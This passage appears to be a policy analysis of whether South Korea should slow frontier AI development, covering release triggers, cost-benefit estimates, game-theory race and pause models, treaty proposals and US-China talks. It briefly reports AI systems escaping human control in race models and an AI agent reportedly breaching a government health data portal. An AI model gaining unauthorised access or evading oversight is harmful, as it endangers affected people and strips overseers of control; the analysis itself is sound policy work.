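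An earlier warning level would leave time to prepare. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and Anthropic announced a model that could finish the attack only two months after releasing it. A Korean model that reached 16 steps could prompt its developer to improve security and plan for a restricted release. Testing twice a year would be too infrequent. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months:

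2^(6 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.4

Testers would therefore need to examine each major model before its release. They would also need separate triggers for other dangers, because UK AISI warns against using its cyber results to judge other abilities. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks identified in international discussions: models that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight.

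When a model reaches the trigger, the developer should first withhold its weights, because publication is the only step that nobody can reverse. The developer could still sell supervised access, and could publish the weights later if further tests were reassuring. It would have to slow or stop training stronger models only if outside evaluators found its safeguards and security inadequate.

The computing for ten attempts at such a test would cost $460, based on the British institute's estimate of $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2. The simulated network and expert staff cost much more. Kim Myung-joo has asked the government for a testing facility cut off from outside networks, so that an accident during a test cannot spread.

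Access to the models is a harder problem. None of the institute's 42 evaluations took place before a model's release, according to Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Newspim reports that Kakao agreed in September to let the institute test its language models before and after release, and later its agents. But Kim said that companies do not usually invite the institute to test their models, and it has no power to stop a release. Unless developers have to submit their models, a company could avoid the trigger by declining the test.

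## What would South Korea lose or gain by slowing down alone?

If South Korea alone slowed its work on general-purpose models, it would hardly reduce the worldwide danger from AI and would fall somewhat further behind. Its government therefore has a good reason to refuse to slow down. But the losses are less certain than officials suggest, and the case for refusing is much weaker if other countries slow down too.

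### The competition argument

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon argued against one in a post whose title said that AI needs "speed responsibility" rather than speed control. He wrote that a country already ahead can adjust its pace, but that slowing down is "an entirely different matter" for one that is catching up and still has to create new markets, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development*. A follower that slows down may lose the chance to develop products and win customers, while a leader would still have the ones it has now.

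Bae also warned that countries without frontier AI might fall behind in industry, national security and future growth, but he gave no figures for these losses. 안 reports that Bae wanted South Korea to move beyond language models to models that interpret images and act on them. The rapid development he was defending therefore includes work on robots and factories, which Amodei's proposal barely touches.

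On 1 October the National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on the debate over controlling the pace of AI. Its standing vice chairman, Ha Jeong-woo, conceded that progress in AI had increased the risks, but said the important thing was to find a way for South Korea to become a leading country, according to 박. He said the country needs safe frontier AI to join the world's top three and to hold an irreplaceable part of the AI supply chain.

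Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of Upstage, went further, saying that slowing down at home could make the gap with the big foreign companies permanent and deepen South Korea's dependence on them. In his view, AI is moving past superintelligence towards systems that evolve by themselves. He wanted South Korea to acquire such technology first and only then consider safety measures and restraint in line with the global trend, 서 reports. Upstage is competing for the government's chips, so it would be among the first to lose from a Korean slowdown.

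Kim Hyun, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party who works on AI legislation, told OhmyNews that the debate about slowing down is for companies already at the frontier. Kim said South Korea is still building its own models and needs skilled people and wide public use of AI. This position combines the competition argument with the low-risk argument.

### When slowing alone pays

A country that considers only its own interests should slow down alone if:

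reduction in risk × what is at stake > cost of slowing

The reduction in risk is how much South Korea's own slowdown would lower the chance of a disaster. The stakes are the damage the disaster would do to South Korea. The loss includes sales, growth and security, minus any money the country saves on chips and electricity.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance that careless AI development somewhere in the world causes a disaster that would cost South Korea 10,000 trillion won. Korean developers are responsible for 1% of that risk. Slowing down would halve their share and cost South Korea 20 trillion won.

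10% × 1% × 50% = 0.05%

0.05% × 10,000 trillion won = 5 trillion won

South Korea would pay 20 trillion won for a benefit worth 5 trillion. The result changes if others slow down as well:

| Who slows down | Share of the risk | Fall in the chance of disaster | Value to South Korea | Cost to South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea alone | 1% | 0.05 percentage points | 5 trillion won | 20 trillion won |
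| A group including South Korea | 10% | 0.5 percentage points | 50 trillion won | 20 trillion won |
| Every country with AI developers | 100% | 5 percentage points | 500 trillion won | 20 trillion won |

With these numbers, a slowdown breaks even once the countries taking part account for 4% of the risk. The table probably overstates the losses from joint action, because South Korea would lose less ground if its rivals slowed down too.

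South Korea would lose more than it gained by slowing down alone, because its share of the risk is so low. The 1% is only a guess, but it is close to South Korea's private AI investment as a share of the American total. The true share could be even lower, since the disasters that worry Amodei would come from the most capable models. It could also be higher, for example if a Korean developer published the weights of a dangerous model.

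Every country with a small share of AI development can make the same calculation. If twenty countries each contributed 1% of the risk, each could sensibly refuse to slow down alone, although together they would be responsible for a fifth of it.

South Korea can gain more than it loses by slowing down alone when the danger is local. If the free chatbot planned for all residents failed, for example, Koreans would suffer most of the damage. Suppose a new service of this kind had a 2% chance of causing 50 trillion won in damage, and three more months of testing would halve that chance. The delay would reduce South Korea's expected damage by 0.5 trillion won, whatever other countries did. South Korea can therefore have good reason to delay a release even if it rejects a slowdown in training.

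### Would falling behind cause the losses Bae fears?

Bae is right that a gap in models can affect the rest of the economy, but the link is weak because Korean factories can use AI without using Korean models. Much of Korean industry already uses Chinese open-weight models, and it would not lose access to them if Korean developers slowed down.

Kim Sung-han, a former South Korean national security adviser, argues in CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* that a technology gains strategic importance only when people use it. He doubts that reaching AGI a few months before China would guarantee the United States a strategic victory. He cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who thinks long-term competitiveness depends on how well AI spreads through industry. If Ding is right, falling a year behind in model development could set South Korea's factories back by much less than a year. But the essay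 contains no measurements, and Kim wrote it to promote an alliance in which South Korea supplies hardware and manufacturing while the United States leads in models.

Growth depends on other things too. *Getting Korea's Narrative Right*, from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, blames weak growth on low productivity in small firms, the slow spread of digital technology outside the big conglomerates, and rigid labour institutions. All of these problems predate the current AI race. A better Korean model would not by itself lead a small parts maker to reorganise its production. ITIF also opposes policies that restrict foreign technology companies in South Korea. Its diagnosis therefore suits American suppliers, but the weaknesses it describes would remain whoever supplied the models.

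Bae later put more weight on how AI is used. On 25 November, according to OhmyNews, he told a government strategy meeting that national competitiveness would depend both on how intelligent AI is and on how safely a country turns AI's autonomous decisions and actions into economic value.

His warning about security is harder to answer. The American export control of June 2026 showed that a foreign government can cut off a model Korean companies rely on, and South Korea needs a fallback in case that happens again. A domestic model a year behind the frontier could still serve as a fallback for translating documents or answering questions from the public. It would be much less adequate in cybersecurity, where attackers might be using a newer model that finds flaws the older one misses.

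South Korea also earns money from AI without owning a frontier model. Its companies lead the world in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI processors need. A Korean slowdown would have little effect on these sales, because the companies building the largest data centres are foreign. An American slowdown might matter more. Lee Seong-yeop said that weaker competition could reduce demand for data centres, GPUs and memory. Choi Byung-ho disagreed because alignment research also needs a great deal of computing power, and he thought demand for Korean memory might even rise.

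HBM also gives South Korea leverage in the supply chain, which was one of Ha's two reasons for wanting frontier AI. Kim Sung-han warned at a Korea Times discussion that South Korea relies too heavily on HBM for this leverage and should extend it to other technologies, such as advanced chip packaging. Doing so would require investment, but not necessarily in a frontier model.

### Does speed close the gap?

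The copying model from the section on whether the gap is closing gives a rough answer. With the partly invented values used there, the gap settles at 16 points. If Korean developers halved the 6 points a year they gain from their own research and the leaders kept gaining 14, it would settle at:

(14 − 3) ÷ 0.5 = 22 points

The extra 6 points equal about five months of progress at the leader's rate. South Korea would avoid losing those five months if it kept its present speed, but it would still be 16 points behind.

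In this model, hurrying would save South Korea less time if the leaders accelerated, although officials often cite accelerating progress as a reason to hurry. Suppose AI-assisted research doubled the leader's gain to 28 points a year. The gap would settle at 44 points if Korean developers kept their present pace, and at 50 if they halved the gain from their own research. The leader would gain those 6 points in less than three months.

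The same model can test Kim Sung-hoon's claim that a slowdown would make the gap permanent. Suppose Korean developers stopped improving their models completely for a year and then resumed as before:

| Time | Gap if copying remains possible | Gap if copying ends during the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 16 points | 16 points |
| End of the one-year stop | 30 points | 30 points |
| One year after resuming | 24 points | 38 points |
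| Three years after resuming | 19 points | 54 points |

If copying remains possible, South Korea recovers more than three-quarters of the lost ground within three years, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy. If copying ends, the gap keeps growing, but most of that growth would happen even without the stop, which accounts for only 14 of the 54 points. Kim's warning is therefore most convincing if the leaders restrict access to their models and methods.

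The table doesn't include the loss of researchers, who might leave a laboratory that stopped for a year. South Korea has trouble keeping skilled workers, so a long halt could do more lasting damage than the model implies. A short delay before a release would probably do much less damage.

### Self-improving AI first, restraint afterwards

Kim Sung-hoon would have South Korea wait to slow down until it had the kind of AI that Amodei's proposed speed limits are meant to prevent. Once a system can improve itself with little human help, evaluators may not have much time to examine each new version.

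Under Kim's plan, South Korea would ever restrain its developers only if three things happened:

chance of restraint = chance of reaching self-improving AI × chance of still controlling it × chance of then choosing restraint

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 80% and 30% gives 12%. Each percentage after the first assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. If South Korea never reached self-improving AI, it would never restrain its developers under this plan, however dangerous their models became in other ways.

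Reaching that level would not remove the objection to slowing down either. The United States and China would probably have reached it earlier and moved on, so South Korea would still be behind and Bae's reason for refusing today would still apply. It would stop applying only if South Korea took the lead or other countries slowed down.

Kim could reply that a country without advanced systems has little influence over international rules and little experience of how such systems fail. But if Amodei is right that researchers can already learn much from current models, South Korea could gain that experience without waiting for self-improving ones. It could keep developing AI and still agree now on what would trigger restraint.

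### A chance to catch up or a barrier

Some Koreans, including Lee Seong-yeop, see a slowdown by the leaders as an opportunity that could help South Korea narrow the gap as it raises its models towards the frontier. In the copying model, if the leader's gain fell from 14 points a year to 7 while Korean developers carried on, the gap would shrink towards 2 points. South Korea could expect a far smaller improvement from slightly speeding up its own research.

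An employee of a Korean model developer, quoted by 안, saw the same opportunity but feared that safety standards designed around the leading companies would become a global norm and keep followers out. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of KAIST, told Seoul Shinmun in October that the calls for restraint mix real concern about future risks with the leading companies' wish to protect their position. He wrote in his column for Korea JoongAng Daily that regulation introduced before latecomers catch up "naturally favors incumbents".

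Others suspect financial motives. A columnist in OhmyNews pointed out that training frontier models is very expensive, and that companies that slow down together can save money without losing ground to each other. Anthropic and OpenAI are also preparing to sell shares to the public. The columnist admitted that this was a guess about their intentions, and even if it is correct, the companies could still be right about the danger.

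Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers, so a rule that applies equally to all developers could protect the larger ones. The barrier objection therefore does not depend on anyone's motives. If a permanent team of outside evaluators cost $3 million per model, that would be 20% of the estimated $15 million that Motif spent on computing power for Motif 3, but 0.3% of a larger developer's $1 billion budget.

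Whether a slowdown helps or hinders South Korea depends on how governments write the rules. Limits on the pace of development that apply only above a capability level Korean models have not reached would slow the leaders and leave Korean developers free to catch up. Requiring every developer to pay for permanent evaluation could slow Korean developers more than the leaders. South Korea could ask for exemptions for less capable models, or for public funding of tests, without opposing restraint at the frontier.

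Choi Jeong-ju, who heads AI research at the Korean company Konan Technology, told Segye Ilbo that if customers start to demand independent verification, Korean companies will compete on their ability to verify models. He warned that if they don't build that ability in time, they will have to buy results from foreign testers. In a column for Newspim, the consultant Ha Min-hoe argues that no country yet leads in "brake technology", meaning tools for checking and controlling AI agents, so South Korea could still come first. The market for such tools may be small, but South Korea could build them without slowing its model development.

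Lee Kwang-hyung does not rule out restraint in the future. He told Seoul Shinmun that if AI became a more tangible threat to humanity, countries would create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to regulate it. The newspaper took him to mean that today's fierce competition shows AI is not yet such a threat. But Lee's column describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be safer if they cooperated. They would keep racing even after the threat became real, so the race is not evidence that AI is safe.

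The column is also more urgent than the interview. It calls for the United States and China to begin talks on safety rules now, and for red lines on nuclear command systems, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous AI. Lee still wants South Korea to "press the accelerator" while the two leaders talk.

### Industrial AI instead of a race to AGI

Other Korean experts would put less effort into the race. Kim Jin-hyung told Segye Ilbo that South Korea should build practical AI for the immediate problems of companies and the country, rather than cling to AGI. He said it would be risky for a country that is behind to stop completely, but that it could attract international criticism if it pressed on alone. In 2025 he had argued that the real AI powers are the countries that use AI well, according to ZDNet Korea's *"AI 3대 강국 향한 우리의 전략"…산·학·연, 한림원서 미래 비전 공유*. Choi Byung-ho would treat AGI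 as a long-term task and concentrate for now on specialised models for manufacturing.

If South Korea slowed only its general-purpose models and moved the money, chips and engineers to industrial AI, it would lose some ground in general-purpose models and gain some in industrial AI. The net loss from slowing would be the difference between the two.

South Korea has manufacturing expertise and factories to offer. At a discussion reported in The Korea Times' *Korea's blueprint* (2026), the former presidential cybersecurity adviser Lim Jong-in proposed turning experienced shipbuilders' knowledge of welding into data for training humanoid robots. Foreign developers cannot get this knowledge by buying more chips. Lee Do-kyung, who runs Bone AI, suggested that South Korea build and repair drones and other AI-powered equipment for the United States and its allies in the region. He said a replacement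 motor could take three to four months to arrive by sea from the American mainland. His company could profit from such a plan, but having factories in the region is a real advantage.

Specialisation does not remove the dependence that worries Bae and Kim Sung-hoon. Many specialised models are built on a general-purpose one, because training a model from scratch is expensive. If that general-purpose model is foreign, its owner can raise the price or stop releasing new versions. Lim therefore wanted South Korea to stay in the frontier competition while it developed industrial AI.

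The government intends to do both, but the country's best engineers cannot work on everything at once. The frontier project's planned 4.7 trillion won could instead pay for industrial data, test sites and specialised models. Kim Young-ok, the chief AI officer of the shipbuilding and machinery group HD Hyundai, listed these three needs at the November meeting where Bae spoke. No published comparison of the two uses seems to exist, so Bae's argument against slowing down leaves out what South Korea might gain by spending the money on industry instead.

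### When a self-interested country prefers a joint halt

The inequality suggests that a country may gain from slowing down jointly with others even when it would lose by slowing down alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference with game theory. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing.

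A state that races improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15% chance that its system escapes control if it wins. A state that pauses develops more slowly, but its system is safe if it still wins. The model uses these values:

- A safe victory is worth 1.
- A safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, while at W = 0 losing is as good as winning.
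- A loss of control costs both states C, whoever caused it. C can be much greater than 1.
- σ measures how uncertain the technology is. When σ is low, the stronger state is more likely to win.

The model produces four situations. When C is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. When C is somewhat lower, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. If one state is far ahead and C is fairly low, the leader pauses while the state behind races to overtake it. When C is too low to outweigh the fear of losing, both race.

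The formulas also show what a follower would do. For a state so far behind that it has almost no chance of winning, the conditions for pausing are:

if the leader pauses: C > W × (1 − e^(−B)) ÷ 0.15 − 1

if the leader races: C > 0.85 × W × (e^B − 1) ÷ 0.15 − 1

B is 0.15 ÷ σ and measures the advantage gained by racing. The first three rows below use values that Roussel and colleagues chose for their comparisons. The last row uses an invented value to represent a follower that loses little if the leader wins, perhaps because the two are allies.

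| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause with the leader | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.9 |

In the first row, the follower pauses with the leader if it considers a loss of control at least 4.2 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. It pauses alone only if it considers a loss of control at least 18.7 times as bad.

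For example, suppose the follower has a 2% chance of winning when both states race, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The chance of losing control is then 15%. It falls to zero if both pause, but only to 14.93% if the follower pauses alone, because the leader will almost certainly win and its system will be just as risky as before.

The follower therefore always does better when both pause than when both race. Its relative chance of winning stays the same, and the danger disappears. The thresholds in the third column are for keeping the agreement once the leader has paused, which is harder. The follower in the example could raise its chance of winning from 2% to more than 8% by cheating, so it keeps the agreement only if it fears a loss of control enough to give up that gain.

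South Korea's alliance with the United States could make slowing down more attractive. If the Americans won safely and shared the benefits, South Korea would lose less than a hostile state would, so W would be lower. Officials who expect export controls and higher prices would choose a higher W. South Korea might also worry more about a Chinese victory than an American one, but a two-player model cannot include both rivals.

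The model by Roussel and colleagues covers only the two superpowers, which seriously limits its application to South Korea. They left out smaller countries because computing power and talent are so concentrated, and they expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. They also treat the race as a single decision, with no option for a state to keep developing AI but with more care. Amodei proposes something close to that option, so the model does not directly test his plan.

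The 15% risk comes from surveys of researchers about various AI catastrophes and is very uncertain. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, but their evidence is public statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes, none of which measures C. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 organised a call to prohibit superintelligence.

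The model still weakens the claim that self-interest always favours racing. A South Korean government that cared only about its own country could refuse to slow down alone but still sign an agreement to slow down with the leading countries. Bae's post gives a reason for refusing to slow down alone, but he does not say on what terms he would sign such an agreement.

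## Can the leaders slow down if followers do not?

If the United States and China both stopped developing stronger models, South Korea would probably take about a year to catch up. A two-year stop would be riskier, although Korean developers would also progress more slowly because they would have fewer new models and methods to learn from. Slowing down without stopping would be safer, and the leaders can restrict a follower's access to chips.

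A leading country that stopped developing more advanced AI could lose its lead, along with the commercial and military advantages. If it stopped because the next models looked dangerous, a follower that built them anyway would create the same danger, perhaps with less safety research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, they expect the next closest developer to catch up, "likely in a couple of years". South Korea ranked third in August 2026, so that developer could well be Korean.

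### Pauses of one and two years

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, so 12 and 24 months are sensible lengths to test. Suppose the leaders stop completely and the follower keeps its pace:

time spent ahead of the leaders = length of the pause − catch-up time

| Catch-up time | Source of the figure | At the end of a 12-month pause | At the end of a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
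| 6 months | Microsoft's study, read as a forecast | Ahead for 6 months | Ahead for 18 months |
| 9 to 13 months | Test indices, August 2026 | Between 1 month short and 3 months ahead | Ahead for 11 to 15 months |
| 25 months | The ministry's assessment for 2024 | 13 months short | 1 month short |

The leaders could not safely stop for even a year if the first figure is right, but they could stop for two years if the last one is. Neither is a good estimate for the best Korean model, because Microsoft measured a lag and the ministry's experts judged the whole field. The middle row is better, but it treats the lag as the time Korean models would need to catch up, which is correct only if they improve as fast during the pause as American models did before it.

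### A follower with less to copy

If the United States and China paused, Korean developers would probably slow down too, because they learn partly from the leaders' open models and published methods, and there would be no new ones during a pause.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this case. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses an equation of the same form as the copying model from the section on whether the gap is closing. If the leader stops:

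catch-up time = ln(1 + copying rate × gap ÷ own gain) ÷ copying rate

With the earlier, partly invented values (a gap of 16 points, 6 points a year from the follower's own research and a copying rate of 0.5), this gives:

ln(1 + 0.5 × 16 ÷ 6) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.7 years, or 20 months

| What the follower does once the leaders stop | Gap after 12 months | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps gaining 14 points a year | 2 points | 14 months |
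| Gains 6 points a year and copies what is left | 5 points | 20 months |
| Gains 6 points a year and can copy nothing | 10 points | 32 months |

The last row is too favourable to the leaders, because nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public. Kimi K3 is one such model. It scores about seven points above the estimate for Motif 3, and Korean developers could keep learning from it throughout a pause. The American models that score higher than Kimi K3 are closed, so their owners could stop selling access to them.

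In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops. He took both numbers from the AI Futures Project, which based them on judgement rather than data. They imply that the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured that share for South Korea.

Amodei's speed limits would need less cooperation from followers than a full halt, because leaders can slow down to some extent without being overtaken. Gan shows that the leader stays in front if it progresses at least as quickly as the follower would without copying, since copying stops helping the follower once the two are level. In the example above, the leaders could cut their progress from 14 points a year to 6 and stay in front, although their lead would shrink.

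### How a competitor's distance affects safety

The calculation so far leaves out how carefully each side works. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of a race in which caution costs speed. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

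score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a losing team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

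When the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second:

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

In an invented example, the United States has a capability of 1.5, China 1.3 and South Korea 0.9, and enmity is 0.5. The American lead over China is 0.2, so the Americans choose a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. China could win only with a safety level below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the Americans win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so China has no reason to cut its safety further. It would have a reason if the Americans chose a safety level above 0.4.

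| Who competes | South Korea's capability | Lead over the second team | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three separately | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| All three separately | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| United States and China as one team | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| United States and China as one team | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |

While the two leaders race each other, South Korea can improve from 0.9 to 1.2 without changing the chance of disaster. Once the leaders work together, they count as one team and South Korea becomes the second, so the same improvement raises the chance of disaster from zero to 40%. A follower's progress therefore matters most when the leaders have agreed to be careful.

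Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk for teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1. At maximum enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams. It rises to 75% with three because the extra team may be close behind the winner. If two teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the chance falls to 50%. Public rankings of AI models give competitors information about capability, which makes this race more dangerous.

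The model fits states poorly. It assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but South Korea would mind an American victory much less than a Chinese one. It also assumes that capabilities are fixed, so a follower cannot copy the leader, and a leader that has slowed down cannot speed up again when a rival approaches. Only the winner's AI can do harm in the model, but in reality a trailing country's AI can already help a criminal break into a network. The model also leaves out states' influence on safety through laws and contracts with companies, and their ability to punish each other outside the race. Its percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate the real danger, but its reasoning about who is second still applies.

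In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors deploy their systems early if they gain a lot by being first, however large the disaster that everyone would share. The earlier model of two superpowers in the previous section gave the opposite result, with both sides pausing if they feared a loss of control enough. The results differ because the models make different assumptions, so the leaders cannot use either result to predict what a particular follower will do.

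### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Two rivals that agree to pause must each still be able to react if the other cheats. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. It is the time a secret programme needs to reach the level at which the leader paused, minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work.

The window shrinks during a pause that both sides obey. Companies keep installing chips for their customers, though nobody uses them to train stronger models. A secret programme that begins in the second year therefore starts from the same models as one that begins on the first day, but has far more computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, although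 the gap in capability has not changed.

A shorter window calls for more inspection. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32

Inspectors must reach that chance within the window, so they have to work faster as it closes.

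| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time in which inspectors must be able to expose a secret programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

Inspection costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the pause. With Gan's numbers, the pause reaches that limit after 18.9 months, when the window is 6.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If restarting takes two months, the limit comes earlier, at month 10.9. If both sides do the same verified safety research during the pause, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

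Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes the race first after restarting. A government that cared only about who finishes first could tolerate a much shorter window.

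#### What a third country changes

Gan's model contains only two countries, but it can be extended to include South Korea as a country outside the agreement. South Korea would be breaking no promise, so it would have no need to hide its progress, and the leaders could follow that progress without inspectors. Their window would be the time South Korea needs to catch up minus the time they need to restart.

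That window would shrink as South Korea bought chips. If it quadrupled its computing power in the earlier example, then under Gan's assumption its own research would add 12 points a year instead of 6, and it would catch up in 12 months instead of 20. The frontier project would give one Korean team about ten times as many chips as each team in the current competition has, but a shortage of data and experienced researchers would probably limit the benefit.

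An outsider can also weaken a pause without coming close to the leaders. Gan's payoffs are based on a 10% chance of catastrophe while both countries comply. If an outsider's work raised that to 12% and nothing else changed, the pause would be worth less to both countries, and the agreement would fail after about 14.5 months instead of 18.9. At 20%, the agreement could not start. Two percentage points is a lot to attribute to South Korea at its present level, so for now this risk comes from outsiders as a group more than from any one of them.

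### A draft agreement and the states outside it

The proposal by Scher and colleagues deals with outsiders directly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and published the draft in November 2025. They concede that the political will for it does not exist.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and form its first Executive Council. The council could later admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". Most members would accept rules that the two leaders had largely settled. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that a small council can respond faster.

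The limits depend on the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Korean developers would not escape the ban by being behind. An H100 processor performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. If 1,000 of them work at 40% of that speed, they reach the limit in less than a month:

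10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Each team in the Korean competition has about 1,000 newer and faster chips. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit of 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. South Korea would give up its attempt to catch up, while the leaders would keep their better models.

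Limits on computing become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, training that once needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would fit under the limit after two years. They therefore propose restricting research into better training methods as well, which would affect Korean universities as much as companies.

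Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. Small laboratories could keep their machines, because 16 H100s at the same 40% would need five years to reach the prohibited level. To find existing chips, governments would combine company reports, sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. South Korea's government ordered a survey of the country's GPUs only in February 2026, so it would still have much of this work to do.

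States that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could add sanctions and visa bans and, if these failed, take stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project. Unauthorised training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's aim, and arguing that the risk was low would be no defence.

South Korea would have more to lose than most outsiders. It needs foreign processors to train its models, and Samsung and SK Hynix need foreign equipment to make memory. If the United States and China agreed on such terms, they could probably stop South Korea from overtaking them, even without its consent. But doing so would cause a serious dispute with an American ally whose factories supply both countries' technology industries.

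### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from such an agreement. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The next round of the dialogue is in November. The Americans call the technology "super intelligence", and Beijing said only that it respected their wording.

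In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government might use the channel to notify the other when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents, and then a common threshold for passing reports on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows.

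In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the dialogue somewhat broader aims. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors judge whether a country was keeping to a limit, but Bessent did not mention one.

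Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted AI kept under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The same day, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and promised not to let anything "control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

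None of this limits training or counts chips. An incident channel helps after an accident, but a government secretly training a stronger model would not use it to disclose that. The channel also includes only the United States and China. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. If an American or Chinese agent broke into South Korean systems, South Korea would be in the same position and would have to ask for information about the breach separately.

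The rivalry between the United States and China is therefore a much larger obstacle to a slowdown at present than anything South Korea does. Even if South Korea agreed to slow down, the United States would still be concerned about China's progress.

### Memory chips as leverage

South Korea can influence the leaders in a way few other followers can, because its companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia's leading AI processors cannot work without. Samsung and SK Hynix together made roughly four-fifths of it in 2025, and SK Hynix alone made more than half. The American company Micron made most of the rest and could not quickly replace the Korean supply.

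If South Korea withheld it, production of new AI processors would fall sharply within months, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres. Computing power would grow more slowly, which should keep Gan's response window open for longer. He found that the agreement in his example would last 18.9 months if computing power doubled every six months, but only 10.9 months if it doubled every three. An embargo could therefore help preserve a pause that the leaders had already agreed on, but it would be a crude way to force them into one.

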